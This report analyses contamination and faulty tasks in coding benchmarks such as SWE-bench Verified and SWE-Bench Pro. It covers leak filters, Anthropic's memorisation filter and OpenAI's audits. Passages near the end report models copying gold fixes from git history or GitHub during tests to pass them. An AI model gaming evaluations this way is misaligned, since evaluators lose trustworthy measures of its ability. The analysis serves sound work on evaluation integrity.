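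The samples removed to make LessLeak-Bench are mainly classic algorithms, exercises from coding websites and code from popular projects. According to Zhou and colleagues' counts for CodeEditorBench, the filter removes 8.4% of the tasks that adapt a program to a new requirement and 5.9% of the debugging tasks. It removes only 0.5% of the tasks that improve working code and one of 2,068 translation tasks. The mix of task types barely changes, because the filter removes only 183 of 5,458 tasks, but a broader search for leaks could change it much more.

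The original SWE-bench Verified represents tested, reviewed bug fixes in 12 popular Python projects. BenchChecker's filter narrows it to the fixes that did not last, while the LessLeak-Bench filter narrows it to tasks without a recognisable duplicate in StarCoder's training files. A score on either filtered set may be a good estimate for that set but poorly predict how a system would do on future bugs. Adjusting for difficulty, as in the earlier comparison of clean and full scores, corrects one known difference but not the others.

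### When little or nothing is left

Removing leaked samples leaves none of the 40 in QuixBugs, so researchers lose a small, simple test of one-line bugs in classic algorithms. Even the full benchmark gave imprecise results, since a system with a 50% pass rate would have a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. A conventional repair tool that does not learn from code can still be tested on all 40 bugs, but its results cannot be fairly compared with StarCoder's.

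Removing leaked samples leaves BigCloneBench with 404 of its 912 samples, which raises the standard error by half if the pass rate stays the same. But removal may also make the benchmark more varied, because almost all the removed samples matched a copy of Elasticsearch. If they did come from that project, the original benchmark mainly tested models on one program, and the remaining samples cover other Java systems better.

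How much is lost also depends on how broadly researchers define a leak. LessLeak-Bench removes 4 of MBPP's 974 problems. The broader definition that Spiesberger and colleagues used would remove every MBPP problem they examined and about three quarters of their Codeforces test set.

### Sound tasks discarded, leaked tasks kept

Every filter removes some clean tasks (false positives) and misses some leaked ones (false negatives). Losing clean tasks makes the benchmark score less precise, and the leaked tasks that remain keep some of the bias in it.

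For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues measured a detection rate of 97.9% and a false-positive rate of 9.0%. If 78.9% of the 500 tasks leaked, the share they found in The Stack v2, these rates give the following result:

| | Flagged and removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| About 395 leaked tasks | 386 | 8 |
| About 105 clean tasks | 9 | 96 |

The cleaned set would have about 104 tasks, of which 8% had leaked. The leaked share could be higher, because 16 leaked fixes (3.2%) were no longer in the projects' code at the cutoff. If BenchChecker missed all of them, leaked tasks would make up about 14% of the set. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The published rates are consistent with 7 false alarms among 78 clean tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 17%.

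Nobody can measure BenchChecker's error rates for Doubao-Seed, because the model's training data are secret, but suppose they match those for StarCoder2. If L of the 500 tasks leaked, BenchChecker would then flag 0.979 × L + 0.09 × (500 − L) tasks. It flagged 326, so L is about 316. About 17 of the removed tasks would therefore be sound, and about 7 of the 174 kept would be leaked.

Labelling errors at this rate hardly affect the score. Doubao-Seed resolved 81.0% of the flagged tasks and 74.7% of the others. If the mislabelled tasks are as hard as correctly labelled ones of the same kind, the true pass rate on clean tasks would be 74.5%, 0.2 points below the measured rate.

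But BenchChecker could have missed many more leaked tasks. It flagged 371 tasks for GPT-4o, which has an earlier training cutoff, and 326 for Doubao-Seed. At least 45 fixes were therefore in the code at the earlier date but had disappeared by the later one. If Doubao-Seed's training data included copies of the projects from the earlier date, at least 45 of its 174 supposedly clean tasks, or 26%, had leaked. The same correction would lower its clean pass rate to about 72.4%.

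LessLeak-Bench has few false positives because people checked every match. Without those checks, the 1,330 false matches for the Java part of CodeReview could have led to the removal of up to 60% of that benchmark's samples.

LessLeak-Bench's weakness is that it misses leaks. If about 395 SWE-bench Verified tasks leaked to StarCoder2, at least 342 of the 447 tasks that LessLeak-Bench keeps would be leaked for that model. The leaked share would fall from 79% to no less than 76%.

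### How long a cleaned version stays valid

A list of clean tasks applies to one model and one training cutoff. For the 15 models that Wu and colleagues compared, the number of clean SWE-bench Verified tasks ranges from 128 for Claude 3 to 174 for Doubao-Seed and two other models from 2025. Newer models have more clean tasks because fixes were overwritten, not because the benchmark is cleaner.

If a leaderboard needs one set of tasks that is clean for every model, that set can't be larger than the smallest clean set for any single model, so it has at most 128 tasks. Adding another model can only shrink the common set or leave it unchanged. With 128 tasks and a pass rate of 78.8%, the smallest gap between two models that a paired comparison could detect would be about 10 points.

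Publishing a cleaned version on GitHub also gives model developers another chance to accidentally train on its tasks, which are already public. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to leave out repositories whose name or description identifies them as copies of a benchmark. This would have excluded the copy of QuixBugs in StarCoder's data, but it would not exclude Django's own repository, which contains the fixes for the Django tasks.

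Even a benchmark without leaks loses value as models improve. Esposito and Zhang describe this with a formula for how well task j separates the leading models:

d_j = φ(θ_j − c) × (1 − z_j).

Here θ_j is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z_j is the task's exposure, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability are equal. As c rises, tasks that once separated the best models become too easy, and filtering out leaks cannot restore their value. Esposito and Zhang's model is theoretical, and they do not fit it to data on leaked samples.

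### Do altered benchmarks still measure the same thing?

Researchers can avoid some of these losses by rewriting leaked questions instead of removing them. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 ways to do this on ten models and five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover science, general knowledge, truthfulness, school mathematics and questions about fictional entities, but not programming.

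They started with models that three detection tests had found clean for all five benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on the original questions, either once with 20,000 unrelated examples mixed in or three times on the benchmark alone. For each version of a benchmark, they recorded which questions the model answered correctly before and after training.

Two measures summarise the results. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and altered versions. Resistance is the share of altered questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the original ones. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance but low fidelity, because the new test would not measure mathematics. The table shows four of the results for MMLU, the general-knowledge test, after the milder training.

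| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Added typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Several kinds of rewriting combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions that require analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Sun and colleagues tested 20 methods of changing benchmark questions to protect against leaks. Small changes preserved the results of clean models but gave almost no protection, while larger changes gave more protection but altered what the benchmark measured. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning gave significantly higher resistance than the unchanged questions on every one of the five benchmarks. The other four methods, which generated new questions from the old ones, gave significantly higher resistance on both benchmarks where they were tested, but their fidelity was between 0.655 and 0.766.

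Rewriting a question can reduce its fidelity to the original. For example, one question was about the age at which a person can vote. The rewritten version added context that limited it to the United States, which made the original reference answer wrong.

Translation into Chinese appears to be an exception on the questions about fictional entities, with 0.962 for fidelity and 0.966 for resistance. These scores are probably weak evidence about translation in general, because a clean model is likely to fail most questions about invented facts in any language. Its results before and after translation would match even if the translation were poor.

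Sun and colleagues compare individual questions because averages can hide a change. A model might solve two of five tasks in both versions of a benchmark, but a different pair each time. The earlier check on SchrodingerRepo relied on average pass rates, so it can't show that each disguised task still tests the same skill.

Measuring a rewritten task's fidelity to the original would require running coding agents on each version several times. If an agent solves a task half the time, two runs of the unchanged task will disagree half the time, so a single comparison could make a perfect rewrite look unfaithful.

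Removing samples does not alter the remaining tasks, so a clean model's results on them stay the same. However, the set covers less, and the fidelity measure does not capture this loss. Some of the leak's effect can also remain after removal. In the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, planting reworded versions of half the MBPP problems also raised the score on the other half, so removing the planted half would not have brought the score back down.

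### Keeping every sample and adjusting for exposure

The alternative is to keep all the samples and estimate how much exposure raised the results. This retains the original mix of tasks and makes comparisons with past results easier. A simple statistical model gives the probability P that a system solves a task as

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty + g × exposure.

Exposure is 1 if the task leaked to that system's language model and 0 otherwise, and g is the effect of exposure to estimate. The adjusted score is the score the statistical model predicts with exposure set to 0 for every task.

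This works only if some tasks leaked to one model but not to another. If a task leaked to every model, the formula cannot separate the effect of the leak on the solve rate from the effect of the task being easy. This is a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, because most of its fixes predate the training cutoffs of nearly all recent models.

BenchChecker's flags differ somewhat between models. Suppose that 45 tasks leaked to model A but not to model B, and that another 129 leaked to neither. These are the group sizes for GPT-4o and Doubao-Seed if every task that is clean for GPT-4o is also clean for Doubao-Seed. The pass rates below are invented.

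| | 45 tasks leaked only to A | 129 tasks clean for both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model B | 45% | 38% | 7 points |

Model B does better on the first group without having seen it, so those tasks seem to be 7 points easier. The remaining 13 points are the estimated effect of exposure on A. Wang's rule for paired results gives a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 30. Data from more models would narrow the interval, but only if exposure had a similar effect on all of them. Wang also notes that earlier efforts to estimate the difficulty of individual questions with models of this type worked poorly because answers vary so much between attempts.

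A simpler option is to give each task the weight 1 − z_j from Esposito and Zhang's formula instead of either keeping or dropping it. This would suit tasks that may or may not have leaked, but it would reduce the bias without eliminating it. Suppose a system solves 50% of 100 clean tasks and 70% of 100 equally hard leaked ones. Its score is 60% if all tasks count equally and 56.7% if the leaked ones count half, still well above the 50% it would have scored without the leak. Researchers would also have to choose the exposure values, which they have no established way to measure.

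Removal needs no estimate of how much exposure helps, and others can easily check it if the researchers publish the list. Whether it improves the estimate of a system's score depends on the size of the leak's effect, b. The typical error of the full benchmark is √(SE² + b²). If the flags are correct and the remaining tasks are representative, the clean subset has only its own standard error. Removal then reduces the typical error if

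b > √(SE_clean² − SE_full²).

By this test, removing 53 tasks from SWE-bench Verified is worthwhile if the leak raised the score by more than about 0.6 points. For the 326 tasks that BenchChecker removes for Doubao-Seed, the threshold is √(3.30² − 1.83²), or about 2.7 points. After the earlier adjustment for difficulty, the remaining drop was 1.2 points, which is too small and uncertain to justify discarding two thirds of the benchmark. For GPT-4, the threshold is about 2.2 points and the adjusted drop was 7.4, so removal probably gives the better estimate even though it leaves only 132 tasks.

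## Can a laboratory filter memorised answers out of its own scores?

A developer can search its own training data and read every patch its models write, which outsiders usually cannot do. In April 2026 Anthropic checked whether memorisation explained the high SWE-bench scores of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, describes a filter that removes tasks whose answers look memorised. After filtering, Mythos Preview kept most of its lead over older Claude models. This is fairly good evidence that copied answers do not explain the whole lead, at least on SWE-Bench Pro. But the filter can't show what the model would have scored without memorisation.

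### How the filter works

Anthropic tries to remove benchmark material before training, but it still saw signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks it examined. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions of the gold patch. The model had apparently memorised the answer, but it might have solved the task without it.

The filter has four steps:

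1. A Claude model, the auditor, compares each generated patch with the gold patch and gives a probability from 0 to 1 that the answer was memorised. It looks for code copied word for word where other solutions were possible, and for distinctive comments that match. Its instructions are to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.
2. A simple rule flags patches that copy a substantial amount of comment text from the gold patch.
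3. Both checks cover every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One flagged attempt by any model is enough to flag the task.
4. Anthropic removes the flagged tasks for all three models and recalculates their pass rates.

The discount matters for short fixes because two programmers could easily write the same two lines for the Django login task. A matching comment is harder to explain as coincidence, because comments do not affect whether the tests pass.

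No probability is an obvious cutoff for flagging a task, so Anthropic repeated the calculation at thresholds across the whole range. A threshold of 1 keeps every task, and lower thresholds remove more.

### What was left of the lead

Anthropic shows the pass rates and the number of remaining tasks at each threshold in a graph. The text gives figures for a threshold of 0.7, which Anthropic chose to catch as many memorised answers as possible. At that threshold, the filter removes 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 narrows by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last two columns below follow from those ranges. SWE-bench Multilingual has tasks in nine programming languages.

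| Benchmark | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Tasks left at 0.7 | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 425–460 | 9.6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 621–673 | 20.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 252–273 | 6.0 points |

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over both older models at every threshold, although the results became erratic at the strictest settings, where fewer than about 30 tasks remained. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. It also cites gains on internal benchmarks that are in no training corpus, but gives no scores for them in this discussion. The filter did not cover SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots and design mockups. Mythos Preview had its largest SWE-bench lead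 on that benchmark (59.0% against 27.1%).

A small change in the lead can hide a large difference on the removed tasks. If the filter removes a share q of the tasks and narrows the lead by d, then

lead on removed tasks = overall lead + d × (1 − q) / q.

If d is 3.5 points, the lead on the removed tasks is 20 points larger than the overall lead when q is 15%, and 40 points larger when q is 8%.

Anthropic describes the same pattern in its graph, where Mythos Preview's pass rate stays about the same as the flagged tasks are added back, while the older models' rates fall. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models did not solve. Memorisation may therefore have raised Mythos Preview's score, and the disagreement is about how much of its lead memorisation explains.

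### An objection written as code

*anthropic-error*, a short simulation by the GitHub user kmdupr33, challenges this argument. It gives each of 500 tasks a random memorisation probability, and a stand-in for Opus 4.6 solves about 80% of them. A stand-in for Mythos Preview solves the same tasks and about half of those that the Opus stand-in failed. Each of these extra successes gets a higher memorisation probability. The newer model's entire 10-point lead therefore comes from answers marked as more likely to be memorised, yet most of the lead survives in a graph like Anthropic's. If the simulation is sound, a surviving lead does not rule out memorisation.

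However, the code filters each model's results using that model's own probabilities, whereas Anthropic removes a flagged task from every model's results. When the code removes a suspicious success from the newer model's results, the same task often still counts as a failure for the older model. The table shows the expected lead under both rules, given the probabilities in the code.

| Threshold | Lead, each model filtered separately | Lead, tasks removed for both | Tasks left for both |
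|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 500 |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points | 360 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points | 245 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points | 134 |

In the simulation, the lead under Anthropic's rule almost disappears when more than 100 tasks still remain. Anthropic reports a substantial lead across the whole range, so the simulation does not reproduce its result.

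But the general objection still holds, because the simulation assumes that the auditor gives memorised answers higher probabilities than other answers. If the auditor could not tell the two apart, the expected lead would stay at 10 points under both rules, even though all of it came from memory. A lead that remains after filtering is less informative when the auditor is less accurate, and Anthropic's account of the filter includes no error rates.

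### One hundred invented tasks

The auditor judges patches by their resemblance to the gold patch. A patch that passes the tests usually resembles the gold patch more than a failing one does, because it has to do the same thing. The filter can therefore remove successes even if no model has memorised anything. The auditor may also miss a memorised fix if the model renames the variables and leaves out the comments.

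Suppose a new model solves 80 of 100 tasks and an old model solves 60, all of which the new model also solves. The new model leads by 20 points. The table covers three possible explanations of the new model's results. In the row with mistaken flags, the auditor wrongly flags a tenth of the new model's successes, including 6 tasks that both models solved and 2 that only the new model solved. In the other rows, the new model solved 10 tasks purely from memory, and the old model failed all 10. Each cell gives the new model's score, the old model's score and the lead.

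| | True ability, without memory | Each model filtered separately | Tasks removed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing memorised, 8 tasks flagged by mistake | 80.0%, 60.0%, 20.0 points | 78.3%, 57.4%, 20.8 points | 78.3%, 58.7%, 19.6 points |
| 10 tasks memorised, all flagged | 70.0%, 60.0%, 10.0 points | 77.8%, 60.0%, 17.8 points | 77.8%, 66.7%, 11.1 points |
| 10 tasks memorised but reworded, none flagged | 70.0%, 60.0%, 10.0 points | 80.0%, 60.0%, 20.0 points | 80.0%, 60.0%, 20.0 points |

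Mistaken flags make both scores too low, because they remove successes and leave every failure in place. But both scores can be too high even when the flags are correct. Neither model could solve the 10 memorised tasks without memory, so removing them leaves an easier benchmark.

Removing flagged tasks from both models' scores brings one model's measured lead over the other close to its true value, provided the auditor catches the memorised answers. Filtering each model's score separately leaves most of the false lead, even with a perfect auditor. Neither method helps with reworded answers.

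The filter still removes tasks based on the models' own answers, so the new model's lead also depends on which tasks are flagged by mistake. If all 8 mistaken flags were on tasks that only the new model solved, its lead would drop to 12/92, or 13.0 points. If they were all on tasks that both models solved, the lead would rise to 20/92, or 21.7 points.

This undermines Anthropic's argument that its rule is conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes tasks that the older models may have memorised. The argument is reasonable for Mythos Preview's own score, since the model probably solved most of those tasks too. It is wrong for Mythos Preview's lead over an older model, because removing tasks that the older model solved every time can only widen that lead. Mythos Preview can at best have matched the older model on those tasks. In the invented example, removing one task that both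 models solved changes the lead from 20/100 to 20/99.

However, evenly spread mistakes would not produce the pattern in Anthropic's graph. In the example with nothing memorised, restoring the flagged tasks raises the old model's score from 58.7% to 60%. In Anthropic's graph the older models' scores fall, so the flags must be concentrated on tasks those models found hard. Memorisation by Mythos Preview would explain this, but harder tasks may also have longer gold patches, which give the auditor more text to match.

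### How much could the filter have missed?

The 8% to 15% of tasks that the filter removes is not an estimate of how many the models memorised, because one flagged attempt is enough to remove a task, so false alarms accumulate. If three models make five attempts each and the auditor wrongly flags 1% of attempts, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14% of tasks if its mistakes were independent. They would probably cluster on the same tasks and affect fewer of them.

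The conclusion depends more on how many memorised answers the filter missed. On SWE-Bench Pro, the smallest remaining lead is about 130 tasks (20.9 points on at least 621 tasks), and the filter removed between 58 and 110. If memorisation explained the whole remaining lead, the filter would have missed more memorised tasks than it caught, even if every flag was correct. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the smallest remaining lead is about 15 tasks, so missing a quarter of the memorised tasks might be enough to explain it. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore best supported for SWE-Bench Pro.

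OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, had tests that reject working solutions. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the benchmark's 500 tasks on average, so it must have passed at least 50 of those with faulty tests. Some of these passes could come from luck or from following a project's usual conventions, and others from memory of the gold patch. It would be useful to know how many of these tasks Anthropic's filter removed.

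The auditor may also miss memorised answers because it is a Claude model itself and was probably trained on many of the same fixes as the models it checks. It could mistake a memorised fix for the one any competent programmer would write.

An outside comparison gives some reason to look more closely at SWE-Bench Pro. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on that benchmark, but only a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. The analysis mentions possible memorisation as a concern, but a model that is unusually good at programming would show the same difference.

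A patch can also match the gold patch because the model found the fix during the test. Machine Herald (2026), a news site, reports that the company Datacurve analysed SWE-Bench Pro and found that about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's involved reading the fix in the project's git history. An auditor that compares only the finished patches cannot distinguish this from memorisation. If Opus 4.6 did the same in Anthropic's tests, its score was too high as well, and Mythos Preview's true lead over it could be larger than reported.

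### What later system cards report

Anthropic published less about memorisation for its next models. It stated in a footnote to the Opus 4.7 announcement that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held after excluding tasks with signs of memorisation. The post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic did not identify the flagged tasks or give the filtered score, and therefore dismisses Opus 4.7's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 64.3% to 58.6%, as not real. The objection is fair, but the conclusion goes too far, because without filtered results for both models nobody can tell whether the lead of about 42 of 731 tasks would shrink or grow.

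Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reports 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, reports 85.2% and 63.2% on the same benchmarks. For memorisation, both cards only refer readers to the Mythos Preview card. That earlier analysis explains the method but can't establish anything about these two models' scores, because the flags depend on each model's own patches.

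Anthropic also changed its description of SWE-Bench Pro. In the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, it describes the benchmark as having "no public ground-truth leakage". In the Sonnet 5 card, it replaces "no" with "reduced". The weaker wording is more accurate, since Anthropic had already reported signs of memorisation on the benchmark in April.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, no longer lists SWE-bench Verified. It reports 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, and its SWE-bench section does not mention a memorisation filter. It also adds DeepSWE, on which Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. DeepSWE's developers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch to avoid contamination. Comparing the two scores does not give an estimate of memorisation, because the tasks differ in many other ways. Anthropic also found that some of DeepSWE's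 hidden tests rejected valid solutions.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination. Anthropic's filter graph covers only Claude models. The Mythos Preview card lists SWE-Bench Pro scores of 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, taken from published results. Anthropic would need the patches behind those scores to filter them the same way, so Mythos Preview's leads of 20.1 and 23.6 points over these models compare unfiltered scores.

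### Knowing the data and wanting a high score

Anthropic made more use of its access to the training data for two benchmarks outside programming. One of them, CharXiv Reasoning, asks questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic searched its pretraining data and found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs there, despite earlier filtering. It then altered 100 questions or images by hand to change the answers while keeping the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, which suggests that memorisation had little effect on the scores.

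MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, was harder to check. Anthropic found many of its images in the training data but could not write enough equivalent questions, so it left the score out of the card.

Anthropic published no comparable search for the gold patches of SWE-bench tasks. With one, it could divide the tasks by exposure without looking at the models' answers, and so avoid the bias in the 100-task example. Few tasks might be unexposed, since Wu and colleagues found most of the SWE-bench Verified patches in a public corpus. The exposed group could also be easier or harder for other reasons. Readers would still learn how many fixes the model had been exposed to, which they cannot learn from the filter.

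Anthropic could also measure the auditor's errors. Every flag on a task created after a model's training cutoff is a false alarm. To measure how many memorised answers the auditor misses, Anthropic could train a model on some gold patches and check how many of the model's copied or reworded answers the auditor flags.

A developer benefits from a high score, and it also chooses the detector, the models to compare and the results to publish. Showing every threshold prevents Anthropic from picking a favourable one. Leaving out MMMU-Pro and acknowledging signs of memorisation also went against its interest in high scores. But readers cannot check the SWE-bench analysis, because the card does not list the flagged tasks or give results for individual tasks. A list would reveal little about the training data, since the tasks and gold patches in these benchmarks are already public.

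Access to the training data also does not help if the developer does not use it. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on 49 mathematics problems drawn from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026, the month of the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic warned that some of the abstracts might be in the training data but had not checked.

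## When is a benchmark replaced instead of cleaned?

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Anthropic still used it in April, but filtered its own results. In July, OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. Leaked answers contributed to OpenAI's decision to abandon SWE-bench Verified, but faulty tasks mattered at least as much in both of its decisions.

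### SWE-bench Verified near its ceiling

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

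In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not cover. For example, one SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed that bug and still failed.

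The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no system could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

Removing the 82 faulty tasks would have left 418, but the fixes for many of those would still have been in training data. Wu and colleagues' clean subsets for recent models contain at most 174 tasks. If faults and leaks are unrelated, removing the faulty tasks from the largest subset would leave about 145, less than a third of the benchmark.

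OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training. It gave examples of models recalling fixes, but these do not show how much exposure raised the scores. The best systems of 2025 scored only about 1 to 4 points lower on Wu and colleagues' clean subsets, after adjustment for difficulty. The low ceiling on scores was therefore the better-supported reason for dropping the benchmark, although Claude Mythos Preview exceeded that ceiling two months later by scoring 93.9%.

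### The successor lasts five months

SWE-Bench Pro looked like a good replacement. Its publisher, Scale AI, reported that the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks, compared with more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI tried to make models recall answers, it had also found fewer and weaker signs of recall on SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, which tracks leading models on a public dashboard, made the same switch. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it cited the performance ceiling of earlier benchmarks.

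The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the July 2026 report on its second audit. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to each project then investigated the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this identified 249 (34.1%).

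OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a full audit that classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That range excludes tasks with weak tests, which are too easy to pass.

### At least 56 passes on broken tasks

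If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, 72.6% are sound. The best system scored 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points of its score must come from tasks judged broken. The table shows the same calculation with the engineers' count.

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
| Tasks solved by the best system | 587 (80.3%) | 587 (80.3%) |
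| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 (7.7 points) | 105 (14.4 points) |
| Broken mainly because of weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes that weak tests cannot explain | 26 | 36 |

These are minimums, calculated as if the system solved every sound task. If it failed 5% of the 531 sound tasks, it must have passed about 83 of the 200 broken ones.

Weak tests explain some of these passes, since an incomplete fix can pass them. The other broken tasks have tests that are too strict or descriptions that are incomplete or misleading, and a system can sometimes pass those by luck. For example, if the tests require a function name that the description omits, a system that follows the project's naming habits may choose the same name. The agent review leaves 170 broken tasks of this kind, so a success rate of about 15% would explain the 26 passes. By the engineers' count, it would have to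 be 20%.

A model could produce the same result by recalling the gold patch, which contains the missing name, or by looking up the answer during the test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

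*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost successes are about twice the 56 passes to be explained, although the model and test conditions may have differed from those behind the 80.3%.

Researchers cannot tell from the score alone which of these explanations is right. They could narrow them down by running the broken tasks without network access or project history, using a model whose training cutoff precedes the fixes. This would rule out recall and lookup, so any pass would have to come from weak tests or luck.

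### What repair achieved

Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro instead of replacing it. They changed 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. These 480 tasks are 66% of the public tasks, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. In 247 of the 480, the main fault was in the grading program or its environment, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests and timed out. The other 233 are 32% of the public tasks, close to OpenAI's estimate.

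Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that an audit by AI agents had flagged. When a description lacked a requirement, they added it. They did not change tests to match a description, and they discarded most tasks whose tests were faulty. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then tried to solve each task with a corrected description. The correction stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

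The repair showed that many failures had come from faults in the tasks. In one case, a program that scans installed Mac applications had to report "Sample" for a file called `Sample.app`, but the description lacked the instruction to remove the ending. Once that instruction was added, all five systems tested solved the task. Of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, 18 had not been solved by any system tested on the old version. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

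However, the repair also left few tasks that the leading systems fail. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%), and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these do not separate the top four systems.

They argue that the repaired benchmark is still useful for comparing weaker systems, measuring cost and speed, and catching faults in new versions of a product. The last two uses are the safest. Comparisons between weaker systems still depend on how much each model was exposed to the fixes in training, because the fixes are older than all the models tested. The new rules prevent a model from looking up a fix during the test, but not from reproducing one from its training data.

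### Tasks newer than the training cutoff

A model cannot have trained on problems that first appeared after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces with their release dates, so researchers can test a model on only those released after its cutoff (Kio, 2024, *SWE-bench-secret*). *SWE-rebench* does the same for work on whole projects, using an automated pipeline that has collected more than 21,000 Python tasks from GitHub and continues to add new ones. A comparison with SWE-bench Verified suggests that some models' scores on that older benchmark are inflated.

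A lower score on newer tasks does not measure leakage, because the newer tasks may be harder. Even Ochiai, a conventional tool that cannot memorise anything, did much worse on newer programs than on Defects4J.

An older model can help separate the effect of exposure from that of harder tasks. Suppose its training cutoff precedes both sets of tasks, and it solves 30% of the earlier set and 20% of the later one. Its odds of success, the number of solved tasks divided by the number of failed ones, fall from 0.43 to 0.25, a factor of 0.58. A newer model that may have seen the earlier set solves 70% of it, giving odds of 2.33. If the later tasks are harder for both models to the same degree, the newer model's odds should fall to 1.36, or 58% solved. If it solves only 50%, the 8-point shortfall is an estimate of the effect of exposure.

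SWE-bench provides little usable data for this method because most of the benchmark's fixes date from before 2023, and the models with early enough training cutoffs were too weak to solve many of the tasks.

New tasks can also leak into training data over time. *DARE* (2026), a study of difficulty in bug-fixing tasks, uses SWE-bench-Live Lite, a fixed set of 300 tasks from a benchmark that was designed to be updated. A fixed set gives every system the same tasks, but each later model may have trained on more of them. If the tasks keep changing instead, scores from January and June come from different tests unless researchers rerun the older system.

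The supply of new tasks also limits precision. If a benchmark gains 50 tasks a month and the latest cutoff among the models being compared was four months ago, only 200 tasks are new to all of them. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error on those 200 tasks is 3.5 points. Adding a model with a more recent cutoff would reduce the number of tasks further.

Replacing a benchmark also means losing its long record of results. *DARE* found results on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for 125 agent configurations, but results for only 20 configurations on SWE-bench-Live Lite. Researchers need task-by-task records to estimate difficulty or to re-rank old systems after a cleaning.

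### Keeping tasks out of public view

Benchmark developers can also withhold tasks. How well this works depends on whether they withhold the list of tasks, the solutions or the code.

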